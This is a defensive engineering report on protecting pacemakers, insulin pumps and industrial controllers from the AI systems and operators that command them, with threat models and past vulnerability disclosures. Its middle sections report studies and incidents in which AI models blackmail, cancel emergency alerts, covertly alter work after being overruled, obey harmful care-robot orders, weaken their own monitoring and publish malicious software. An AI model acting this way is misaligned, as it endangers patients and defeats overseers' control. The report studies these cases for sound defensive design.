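# Securing implants and safety-critical devices against the AI systems that manage them

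## The devices and the chain of software that commands them

Safety-critical devices are machines that can injure or kill someone if they do the wrong thing or stop doing what they should. Some are implanted in the body, like pacemakers and brain stimulators. Others are worn on a belt or stand beside a hospital bed, and many more run the boilers, pumps and valves of factories and waterworks. Nearly all of them now contain software, and other software on phones, clinic computers and company servers adjusts their settings. AI does a growing share of this adjusting. The AI system that sets, adjusts or approves what a device does is its managing AI. The operator is the company, hospital, plant or state body that runs the managing AI or keeps remote control of the device. Both are authorised controllers, meaning that the device's makers designed it to accept commands from both.

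Security engineers usually try to keep unauthorised users out. A harmful command from an authorised controller is harder to stop, because the command is valid and access controls let it through.

### The devices

A pacemaker is a battery-powered pulse generator, usually under the skin of the chest, that keeps the heart from beating too slowly. An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart for dangerous fast rhythms and ends them with a strong shock. Surgeons implant these devices in hundreds of thousands of patients every year, according to *Security Challenges For Medical Devices*, a review article from the mid-2010s, and many of those patients could not live without a working device. Clinicians can change many settings, including the lowest and highest permitted heart rate.

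An insulin pump delivers rapid-acting insulin under the skin of people with diabetes. Many wearers pair it with a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that sends a reading every few minutes. A deep brain stimulator sends electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. A spinal cord stimulator sends pulses to the spinal cord to treat chronic pain. Brain-computer interfaces record brain activity and translate it into commands for a computer or a prosthetic limb, and some also stimulate the brain. Hospital infusion pumps deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's vein at a programmed rate.

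The industrial counterpart is the programmable logic controller, or PLC, a rugged computer that reads sensors many times a second and opens valves or starts motors in response. Like a pacemaker, it turns a stored number into a physical action, and that number usually comes from outside the device.

### One command, link by link

A cardiologist deciding whether to raise a patient's lowest permitted heart rate starts with data from the implant. *Security Testing of the Pacemaker Ecosystem* (Bour, 2020) describes how one manufacturer's system delivers this data, and Bour considers other brands' systems similar. A unit in the patient's home downloads the implant's log and sends it over a mobile or telephone network to the manufacturer's servers, and the cardiologist reads it through an online platform. The manufacturer runs the servers and supplies the home unit, so it can change what the cardiologist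 sees.

The cardiologist then enters the new rate on a programmer, a computer in the clinic that communicates with the implant at close range. Clinic staff can alter the command at this link, and so can anyone who controls the programmer's software. *Security Challenges For Medical Devices* points out that a compromised programmer could send settings other than the ones the cardiologist chose. Inside the implant, the manufacturer's firmware (the device's built-in software) is the last place where the command can be altered. It stores the value and turns it into pulses to the heart.

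Corrupt data at the start of this chain can do as much harm as a corrupt command at the end. If the home unit or the server supplies wrong values, even a careful cardiologist may choose a harmful setting, and every later link will pass it on unchanged.

When that review appeared, remote follow-up of pacemakers was read-only, though researchers were already looking at remote programming. A server therefore could not change a pacemaker's settings without a clinician in the same room as the patient. Insulin pumps have moved away from that arrangement. In June 2026 MiniMed (2026) launched its first pump controlled from a phone app in the United States. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes systems in which the phone may run the control algorithm itself or merely forward data to a cloud server, while some Medtronic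 systems combine controller and pump in one device. A phone also adds the wearer, the app's publisher and the company that maintains the phone's operating system to the chain.

In UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, a clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the glucose targets. The company's cloud software then computes each instruction, and the patient carries it out. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a plan that lists changes the company may make later. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, these include an update to "the maximum configurable insulin dose". The company can therefore change the highest dose that clinicians are able to set, subject to the testing in the plan.

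### A closed loop, five minutes at a time

A closed loop is a cycle in which a device measures, decides and acts without a person approving each step. One example is the Omnipod 6, an insulin pump that sticks to the skin, whose algorithm FDA (2026) cleared on 29 June. A glucose sensor sends readings to the pump by Bluetooth. Every five minutes, or 288 times a day, the algorithm forecasts glucose over the next 60 minutes, compares the forecast with a user-set target between 100 and 150 mg/dL, and increases, reduces or pauses insulin. It also adapts to the wearer's insulin history and how often they dose by hand.

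The forecast is there because both ends of the loop are slow. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, so its readings trail the blood, and the lag matters most after meals and during exercise, as *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* explains. Insulin is slow too. Ngabonziza and colleagues use a long-established model of the body's response, which in simplified notation has two lines:

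dG/dt = −(a + X)·G + a·G₀ + M

dX/dt = −b·X + c·(I − I₀)

G is glucose and G₀ is its resting level. M is the rate at which a meal raises glucose. I is insulin in the blood and I₀ is its resting level. X is insulin's current effect, and a, b and c are constants that vary from person to person. I appears only in the second line. A dose raises I, which gradually builds up X. X then keeps lowering glucose until it decays, even if the pump stops, because the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

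This happened to a participant in a 13-week trial of the earlier Omnipod 5 in adults with type 2 diabetes. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for that algorithm records one severe episode of low blood sugar, after someone requested a larger manual dose than the meal needed. The algorithm stopped delivery an hour later as glucose fell, but the episode still occurred. The participant recovered by eating carbohydrate. This matters to designers because an excessive dose is harder to reverse than a missed one. A loop can make up a missed dose later, with some harm from the delay, but after an excessive dose it can only stop delivery and wait.

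Current loops are not fully closed. Almost every system on the market still requires the wearer to enter the carbohydrate in each meal, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*. The exception is the iLet Bionic Pancreas, which needs only body weight at the start and a rough description of each meal. But systems are clearly moving toward full automation. In the last phase of the Omnipod 6 trial, participants gave themselves nearly 50% fewer manual doses, with no clinically meaningful change in the time their glucose spent in the normal target range. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discusses a first human trial of another algorithm, MiniMed Vivera, in 24 adults. Early results suggest that it may hold glucose targets without meal announcements. Isaacs (2026), also in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports a new consensus framework for what a "fully closed-loop"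 system must achieve, whatever technology it uses. Full automation removes the chore of announcing meals, but it also removes a moment when a person looks at the numbers.

### Fixed rules, learned models and agents

People use "AI" for several kinds of software, and the differences matter to anyone who has to check it. A fixed algorithm follows rules that its designers wrote, so the same inputs and stored settings produce the same output. A learned model gets its internal values from training data. Large language models are learned models that produce text, usually with some built-in randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. An AI agent is software that uses such models to take actions on its own.

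These distinctions broadly follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with eight other agencies from seven countries. "Operational technology" means computers that control physical equipment. The guidance's broadest category of AI includes ladder logic, a decades-old style of PLC program that imitates a relay wiring diagram, so a claim that AI runs a plant may refer only to conventional control software.

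Most approved closed loops are near the fixed end. One common design for insulin is model predictive control, in which the controller uses a model of the body to forecast the results of possible doses, scores each forecast against the target, delivers only the first step of the best plan, and repeats the process with the next reading. A tester can give such a controller a representative range of inputs and check its outputs. With generative AI, the range may be too large to test this way in practice, as the FDA acknowledged in a discussion paper covered in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

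Adaptive deep brain stimulation is the other approved example. A conventional stimulator sends pulses at settings a clinician has chosen. An adaptive one also measures brain signals and changes its pulses in response, which is why Hannon (2026), in *Developing adaptive deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's*, likens it to a pacemaker. Newronika (2026), a company in Milan, announced in July that its adaptive system had received the CE mark, the certification a device needs for sale in the European Union. The control rule is often simple, such as raising stimulation when a brain rhythm linked to stiffness grows stronger.

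Some approved devices now include language models as well, but so far other software does the calculations. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, is marketed as the first cleared medical software with a language model that speaks to patients. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation and a locked, deterministic algorithm sets the dose. The FDA's conditions for later changes require the dosing logic to stay deterministic. Steptoe expects the next companies to give the model slightly more of the decision with each product. Language models that set the insulin dose themselves are still research systems.

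### How much AI controls today

Few of the AI medical devices on regulators' lists deliver treatment. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's public list up to June 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology. Neurology had 73, and its recent growth came mostly from surgical navigation and software that analyses brain waves and sleep. Clinical chemistry, the panel that reviewed the Omnipod 6 algorithm, had nine.

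*Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) sorted an earlier version of the list, with 1,357 entries, by function. Software that interprets images or signals made up 57.5% of entries, and decision support, such as alerts and risk scores, made up 28.0%. Treatment planning and therapeutic support, which includes radiotherapy planning, surgical robots and dose calculators, made up 7.7%. Only 16 entries were in the FDA's highest risk class, which includes pacemakers.

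These counts probably understate how common automatic control is. The FDA compiles the list mainly by searching device summaries for AI terms, so a closed-loop controller can be left off if the manufacturer describes it in other words. The Omnipod 6 summary does not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", although the device's algorithm makes a dosing decision every five minutes. The list also counts authorisations, and one authorised algorithm may run on many patients' devices.

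CISA and its partners map the uses of AI in industry onto the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's computers in levels from the sensors at the bottom to the business offices at the top. They list established and potential uses together and do not count them.

| Level | What sits there | Example uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
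| 1, local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state |
| 2, local supervision | Control-room systems for one process or line | Early signs of equipment faults, with alerts to staff |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Production management and historical data | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to staff |
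| 4 and 5, business networks | Company IT | Language models and agents for workflow; analysis of plant data and security threats |

Level 1 deserves the most scrutiny because a model's output there can reach a valve or motor with no person in between. The examples at levels 2 and 3 are alerts and recommendations. The agencies place language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where the models may work on data exported from the plant.

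*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies, published up to March 2026, of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and graded how much authority each study gave the model. The grades range from a model that advises while a person acts to one that issues commands with direct safety implications, such as an emergency boiler shutdown, without human oversight. No study reached the highest grade, but four let a model act alone in low-stakes matters like comfort settings. One system issued temperature settings in a real office during two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks, but no study reported sustained operational use.

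That is good evidence about research but weaker evidence about practice, since vendors can install systems without publishing anything. The reviewers also attribute the empty top grade to restraint among researchers, which a building owner looking for savings may not share.

### Safe states, and why an implant is different

The safe state is the condition a device should enter when control fails. For a factory press, it is usually "off". A local failsafe is any protection that works inside the device without a network or the managing AI. A hardware interlock is a physical or electrical mechanism that blocks a dangerous action whatever the software commands. For example, the door switch of a microwave oven cuts the power when the door opens.

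If the Omnipod 6 receives no sensor readings for 20 minutes, a local failsafe switches the pump to a steady background dose, at the pre-programmed rate or a rate based on past use, whichever is lower. The pump keeps delivering insulin because a person with type 1 diabetes makes none, and going without it leads to severe high blood sugar and sometimes to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Missing data triggers this failsafe, so valid but harmful settings would not activate it while plausible readings kept arriving.

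The same problem is more serious in pacemakers, since some patients depend on the device for every heartbeat. Pacemakers also have constraints that a plant engineer rarely faces. The battery has to last for years, and every calculation and radio message drains it. Memory and processing power are scarce. For example, one research platform for pacemaker hardware uses a very limited 8-bit microcontroller. Bour describes the trade-off between strong security and low power as difficult.

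The devices also differ greatly in how easily they can be replaced. An Omnipod wearer changes the pump about every three days, and a factory can swap a faulty controller during a maintenance stop, but fixing a failed component of a pacemaker or defibrillator almost always requires surgery. If the hardware lacks a protection when it is implanted, it may therefore go without it for a decade, while the external software that manages the implant changes many times.

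Access controls that keep out a hostile operator could also keep out doctors in an emergency. An unconscious patient may arrive at a hospital where the staff have never seen the implant but need quick access to it.

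## Stating who the adversary is

A threat model is a written statement of what a design must protect, who or what could cause harm, and what that adversary can do at the start. It usually begins with an outside attacker, who has no granted access and must break in, and much of the document lists ways to do so. An authorised controller already has access, so the threat model has to cover how much harm the controller's valid commands could do.

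### Insider risk when the insider is software

Security officials use the term "insider threat" for harm from someone with valid access. NIST, the US standards agency, has a glossary entry, *insider threat*, that defines it as the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The Department of Commerce defines "insider risk" in nearly the same words. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* adapts the idea to any organisation and sorts the causes into carelessness, accident, deliberate harm, collusion with an outsider, and contractors or vendors with partial access.

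All three definitions require authorised access and harm, and none requires intent. That suits a device designer, who doesn't have to decide whether an AI system intends anything. A dangerous dose command sent to an insulin pump is just as dangerous whether the sender meant harm or made a mistake.

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) apply the definition of insider risk to AI models. Their June memo comes from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. US agencies now give AI models authorised access to classified networks, sensitive data and cleared staff. In experiments, models have sabotaged work, lied about it and covertly tried to use prohibited tools. The memo argues that this combination of authorised access and harmful action makes the models an insider risk, and that existing programmes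 may miss them because most define an insider as a person. It recommends testing models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even when a model evades the testing and monitoring.

The memo is about national security, but its central argument applies equally to a pacemaker. However, its claim that AI insiders are "functionally indistinguishable" from human ones is too strong. Unlike an employee, a managing AI has no career to lose and isn't restrained by fear of prison. One employee can also do only a limited amount of work in a shift, while a single version of the AI may control every pump in a product line, so one defect can affect all the wearers at once.

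The official definitions also treat the organisation as the victim. With an implant, the patient's body needs protecting, and the organisation may be the adversary. The hospital, the manufacturer and any state body with remote control of the device all count as insiders.

### Four cases, and what each can reach

A managing AI may pursue a goal that nobody intended. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "agentic insider threat" and attributes it to subtle errors in the goals an AI learns in training. Such an AI can tamper with any setting it is allowed to change and with the data and advice it passes to clinicians. It may also adapt to safeguards, for example by keeping each command within the normal range or behaving well under test. Evaluation before deployment does catch some of these models, because real models do not behave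 so consistently. The survey concludes that such evaluation cannot detect the threat, but that follows from its definition, which covers only agents that behave correctly under evaluation.

A managing AI may also send a harmful command by mistake, with the same access and no sign of uncertainty. This is easier to catch because the AI does not hide or adapt, but it repeats the error. If a dosing model misreads one glucose pattern, every wearer with that pattern gets the wrong dose. Any software can fail like this, including a fixed algorithm.

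In the third case, someone plants hostile text in what the AI reads, an attack known as prompt injection. A language model takes in its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so a sentence in a patient's message or a clinical note can act as an instruction. The attacker has no access to the device and uses the AI's access instead. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) cites a study in *JAMA Network Open* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) that found commercial models highly vulnerable to prompt injection when they give medical advice. A controller that reads only numbers can't be attacked this way, although false sensor readings can still mislead it.

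Finally, the operator may order harm while the AI works as designed. The operator can instruct the managing AI, replace it or bypass it. The operator often also holds update authority, the power to change a device's software, settings, limits or keys, and may keep the logs an investigator would want. How operators have used control they kept after a sale is the best guide to how likely such orders are.

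| Source of harm | Valid access at the start? | What it can reach | Adapts to safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing AI with an unintended goal | Yes | Settings it may change; data and advice it passes on | Possibly |
| Managing AI in confident error | Yes | The same | No |
| Managing AI steered by hostile text | The AI has it, the writer does not | The same, while the text stays in its inputs | The writer may |
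| Operator who orders harm | Yes | All of the above, plus software, limits, keys and logs under its control | Yes |
| Outside attacker | No | Nothing until a break-in succeeds | Yes |
| Random fault | Needs none | The failed part and whatever depends on it | No |

Engineers already know how to handle the cases in the last two rows. Access controls are the main defense against an outside attacker. But once an attacker has taken over the operator's servers, the device cannot distinguish the attacker from the operator. So even a manufacturer that trusts itself completely has a reason to design against a hostile operator.

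Random faults, such as a worn part or a flipped bit of memory, are not deliberate, and engineers can estimate their rate from failure records. Duplicating a part protects well against them. If two independent parts each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a year, the chance that both fail that year is one in a million. That calculation does not hold for an authorised controller that can send the same bad setting to both parts. Both then go wrong together, so the second part adds almost no protection.

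### Why a genuine command can still be wrong

Authentication is the check on who sent a command. In one simple arrangement, the device and its controller share a secret key K. The controller computes a short tag t from the key and the message m, and sends the message and the tag together. The device repeats the calculation and compares:

accept m only if t = Tag(K, m)

A match shows that someone holding the key sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. Authorisation is a separate check, on whether this sender may give this kind of command. Whether the command is right for the patient is another matter again, and it depends on x, the patient's condition at that moment:

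m is right only if m is in Safe(x)

Safe(x) is the set of commands that would not harm a patient in condition x. The first line does not include the patient's condition, so two requests for ten units of insulin can carry equally valid tags even if one covers a large dinner and the other arrives at bedtime with glucose already falling. The oversized manual dose in the Omnipod 5 trial was also a permitted request.

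Stronger cryptography does not protect a device from the AI system that manages it, because it verifies who sent a command but not whether the command is safe. It is still worth having, since it keeps outsiders away and can give investigators a record of which key sent each command.

The device can only partly check the second line itself. A pump has the latest sensor reading and a record of how much insulin it has delivered, but it has no information about what the patient is about to eat. It can reject commands that no condition of the patient would justify, but it cannot confirm that a plausible command is the right one.

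If a device checks the managing AI's commands against a glucose forecast that the same AI supplies, the AI could get a harmful command accepted by falsifying the forecast. A threat model should therefore list which measurements reach the device without passing through the managing AI or the operator.

### How AI models behave when they hold authority

The best-known experiment on the first case is *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The law firm DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes how researchers put 16 leading models to work as agents in fictional companies, with harmless business goals, synthetic company information and tools such as email. The researchers then made the company's direction conflict with the model's goal, or threatened to replace the model. Every model misbehaved in some form. In the study's blackmail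 scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest blackmail rate, at 96%.

One scenario resembles managing a safety-critical device. An executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. The model had authority to cancel the automatic alert that would have brought the emergency services, and most of the models tested would do so.

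Anthropic acknowledged that the setting was contrived. The researchers had closed off the ethical ways for a model to reach its goal, and DLA Piper notes that models behaved ethically once the threats and conflicts were removed. The 96% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often an AI would blackmail someone in ordinary work. A more useful result for designers is that telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but did not end it, so an instruction in a prompt cannot replace a limit built into the device.

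Later models do much better on these tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), written at Anthropic, reviews the 2025 results. According to The Jerusalem Post, the company changed its training to explain the principles behind good conduct, and Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have had perfect scores on the agentic misalignment evaluation. This is real progress, but the developer knew the test well.

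In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in new simulations. They separate harmful compliance, where a model carries out a user's harmful request, from agentic misalignment, where it acts on its own motivation against instructions. In one simulation, run 20 times with each of 12 models, a project lead had overruled an agent's objection to a research project. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of its runs, one other model acted covertly once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs. Models far more often interfered and openly admitted it, in as many as 13 of 20 runs for one model.

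Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they had searched for scenarios that produced failures. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned that it might be in a test, and a model may act differently when it recognizes that possibility. The differences between models still matter to an implant's maker, because the operator may replace one model with another years after surgery, and the maker may have no control over the choice.

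The April 2026 study by Nakao and Takemoto is the nearest experiment on an operator who orders harm. They put 72 language models in control of a simulated health-care robot and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories. The instructions included ignoring an emergency alarm and giving one patient another patient's medicine. Each model received a description of a patient room and a list of 11 robot skills, and could respond with an action or a refusal. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

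On average, 54.4% of a model's responses obeyed, with rates for individual models ranging from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. This gap is a problem for hospitals because privacy rules often make it hard to send patient data to an outside company, which leaves open-weight models as the easiest to use.

Models refused theft and destruction fairly reliably. They did worse at refusing to delay an emergency response or tamper with a device. One of the device instructions tells the robot to increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine immediately. A doctor might give the same order during a rescue. Nothing in the sentence settles whether it is right for the patient, so a model that judges orders by their wording has little to go on. (It also means that some of the "violations" in that category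 are open to dispute.)

Two simple remedies did little. Models with extra medical training were no safer overall, with lower violation rates in only 7 of 14 pairs. A reminder to act responsibly cut the average violation rate among the 17 worst models from 90.1% to 84.6%, but it also caused one medical model to refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions.

The study has limits. No physical robot moved, the researchers switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, and GPT models both wrote the instructions and judged the responses. Newer models tended to be safer, and the newest one tested dated from April 2026, so today's best models may well refuse more often. But even a perfect refusal rate would offer little protection against a hostile operator, who can switch to a model that obeys or send the command without any AI.

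In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the models connected to the internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards used in released versions.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence otherwise. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model largely carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company faults the model for biased reasoning, because it interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and for recklessness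 in pursuing the task.

Claude Opus 4.7 is an example of confident error. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the target as a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered it because the company was reachable from the test network and shared a name with the fictional target. It almost never questioned that assumption. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

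Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated replication, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. METR, which evaluates AI models, is investigating independently.

Two details matter more for device design than those rates. The company's testing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The kind of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it classified the setting as simulated based on that reasoning. A device should therefore give no weight to the managing AI's explanation of why a command is safe.

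In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope.

These experiments and incidents all involve language models, but most approved closed-loop systems still run fixed or nearly fixed algorithms. If the managing software is a model predictive controller and there is no language model upstream of it, the designer can reasonably set aside unintended goals and hostile text, but not confident error or the hostile operator. It is still safer to design for all four cases from the start, because the company behind the software can replace it during the life of the implant.

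### What a capable adversary can do in December 2026

A threat model also has to specify how skilled the adversary is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests the skill of AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the 32-step task, which would take a person about 20 hours, according to AISI.

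By December, the institute had built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models compromised it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of these took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

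Thesis9 also lists the conditions that made the task easier. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The target was an office network, which is very different from a pacemaker. Industrial equipment is closer to the systems these models have already beaten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview also completed the institute's industrial control range in 3 of 10 tries.

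A threat model should not assume that a managing AI built on a frontier model will stay within the access it was granted. If only a firewall or a password separates the AI from the server that signs firmware updates, the designer should treat that server as within its reach. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Implant designers have to look further ahead, because a pacemaker may stay in the body for ten years, and models went from partial success on a weak network to complete success on a hardened one in about eight months.

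### The objection that no patient has been harmed

A sceptic can fairly object that no implant is publicly known to have harmed its wearer because of the AI managing it, and news coverage up to early December 2026 seems to support this. *Insulin Pump Fails, Woman Goes Into Coma, Now Sues* (2026) covers the closest case, a Florida woman's lawsuit against Medtronic over a pump that allegedly failed. *4 medtech giants face spinal cord stimulator lawsuits* (Eydis, 2026) describes claims of electric shocks and worsening pain. *‘Smart’ Implants Are Driving Up Health Costs* (Tahir and Norman, 2026) reports on two patients who say they learned only after surgery that their new knees could transmit data. In *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (The News International, 2026), the alleged harm came from the advice of a chatbot that controlled no device.

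The objection has some merit. Extra protection uses battery power and memory, adds parts that can fail, and may delay a useful treatment. If the adversary never appears, the protection has made patients slightly worse off.

But a record of no known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A statistical rule of thumb is that if n device-years pass without an event, the yearly rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about 3/n. A hundred thousand device-years without an event would put the rate below about 3 in 100,000. That holds only if someone would have recognised every event. A harmful dose that the settings allow looks much like any other dose in the pump's log, and doctors may blame the harm on the illness or a faulty part. If they recognised only one event in ten, the bound would rise to about 3 in 10,000. The count also comes from years in which language models controlled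 almost no implants, so it is weak evidence about a future in which they do.

Safety engineers do not usually wait for a first victim before adding a protection. The maker of a microwave oven fits the door switch before anyone has burned a hand in that model. Waiting is a particular problem with implants, since adding a missing hardware protection later may require another operation for every patient. This reasoning justifies cheap, simple protections but not every possible one, and a designer still has to weigh each protection against the harm it might cause.

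### A threat model for one pump

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes each threat by its position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Those fields work for devices, with an added field for what the adversary cannot do. For a hypothetical insulin pump that takes commands from a phone app and a cloud service, the entries might read as follows.

- **What to protect.** The wearer, from too much insulin, which is the more urgent danger, and from too little.
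- **Position.** The adversary can send any command that the app or the cloud service can send, with valid keys, at any hour and to every pump at once.
- **Knowledge.** It knows the wearer's history, the pump's design and the tests that the pump passed.
- **Goal.** Unspecified. The design should not depend on guessing a motive.
- **Persistence.** It stays until someone independent of the operator notices, and it may survive a restart or an update.
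- **What it cannot do.** It cannot alter the pump's physical parts or stop the wearer from taking the pump off.

The last entry needs the most care, because every protection in the design will depend on it. Each item should refer to a physical fact or a mechanism that someone can test, never to a policy or a promise. The part about taking the device off does not apply to a pacemaker. The claim that the adversary cannot raise the maximum dose, which a designer might also want to add, is false if the pump stores the maximum in firmware that the operator can replace remotely.

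## What public disclosures about implants show

Security researchers have published weaknesses in implants and insulin pumps since 2008, and regulators have responded with warnings, recalls and software updates. Nearly all of this work assumes an outside attacker. The closest public case to a hostile operator is a remote connection built into Contec's bedside patient monitors, which are not implants. The record still helps designers guard against an authorised controller, because a few of the remedies restrict every sender, including the manufacturer.

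### Early studies and the insulin pump recall

*Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008) was an early laboratory study of one commercial defibrillator model, tested with no patient attached. The device sent patient data without encryption and did not properly check who was sending it commands. Someone close by could therefore read the data, change settings or switch off treatment, but no recall followed.

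The researchers proposed authentication powered by the incoming radio signal rather than the implant's battery, and a sound to warn the patient when someone tried to communicate with the implant. An authorised controller would pass the authentication but still set off the sound, and a patient whose device gets a new instruction every five minutes will soon ignore it.

The next disclosures concerned insulin pumps. Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, credit Li, Raghunathan and Jha with the first demonstrated attacks on one, in 2011. Li and colleagues suggested defences including codes that change with every message and signals that travel only through the wearer's body. Such signals would exclude any sender not in contact with the wearer, although a distant server could still relay commands through something the wearer carries.

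In October 2016 Animas, then part of Johnson & Johnson, warned roughly 114,000 users in the United States and Canada that someone nearby could interfere with the radio link between their OneTouch Ping pump and its remote control. Animas said users could turn the radio off or set limits in the pump on a single dose, the two-hour total and the daily total. The pump would then sound an alarm and refuse any dose that exceeded a limit, regardless of who requested it.

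The best-known pump case is Medtronic's June 2019 recall of its MiniMed 508 and MiniMed Paradigm insulin pumps. The FDA warned that someone nearby could connect to the pumps and change their settings, which could give the wearer too much or too little insulin. Medtronic could not adequately fix the pumps with an update, so it offered newer models instead. The company had identified about 4,000 US patients who might be using the pumps, and the FDA knew of no confirmed harm. The pumps could not distinguish the wearer's own software from a stranger's, and some wearers had sought them out because this weakness let them run a home-made closed loop.

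### St. Jude, Abbott and the short-seller

In August 2016 Muddy Waters, a short-selling investment firm, published a report alleging serious flaws in heart devices from St. Jude Medical. The firm stood to profit if St. Jude's share price fell. It had agreed to pay MedSec, the security company that did the research, a licensing fee and a percentage of any profits, according to NDTV. The shares fell sharply. St. Jude contested the claims and sued for defamation, The Washington Times (2017) reported.

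The University of Michigan's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016) describes what a group of security researchers and a cardiologist found when they then checked the evidence. Muddy Waters had presented error messages as proof of a "crash attack" on a defibrillator. The Michigan group got the same messages from a new, working defibrillator of the same model because its wires weren't connected to heart tissue. Kevin Fu, a computer scientist in the group, called Muddy Waters' report inconclusive, not false.

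Fu was right to be cautious, because MedSec had found real weaknesses elsewhere in the system. CISA's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017) credits MedSec with finding one in Merlin@home, the unit that sends an implant's data from the patient's home to the company. The transmitter and the company's server communicated without any check of their identities, so a skilled attacker could interfere from a distance. St. Jude corrected this with new software, which the transmitters installed automatically over several months. The FDA confirmed the weaknesses and said it had no reports of harm, according to Fortune (2017).

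In August 2017, after Abbott had bought St. Jude, CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) listed three weaknesses that MedSec had found, this time in the pacemakers rather than the transmitter. Someone nearby could get past the authentication and send commands. The pacemakers also accepted an unlimited number of radio wake-up requests, which could run down the battery. Two of the model families transmitted patient information without encryption.

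These weaknesses affected about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States and roughly three-quarters of a million in total, according to ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found*. RAPS describes the episode as the first FDA recall over cybersecurity risk. In this recall, Abbott wanted patients to visit a clinic for new firmware (Mezher, 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*), and neither Abbott nor the FDA recommended removing pacemakers as a precaution.

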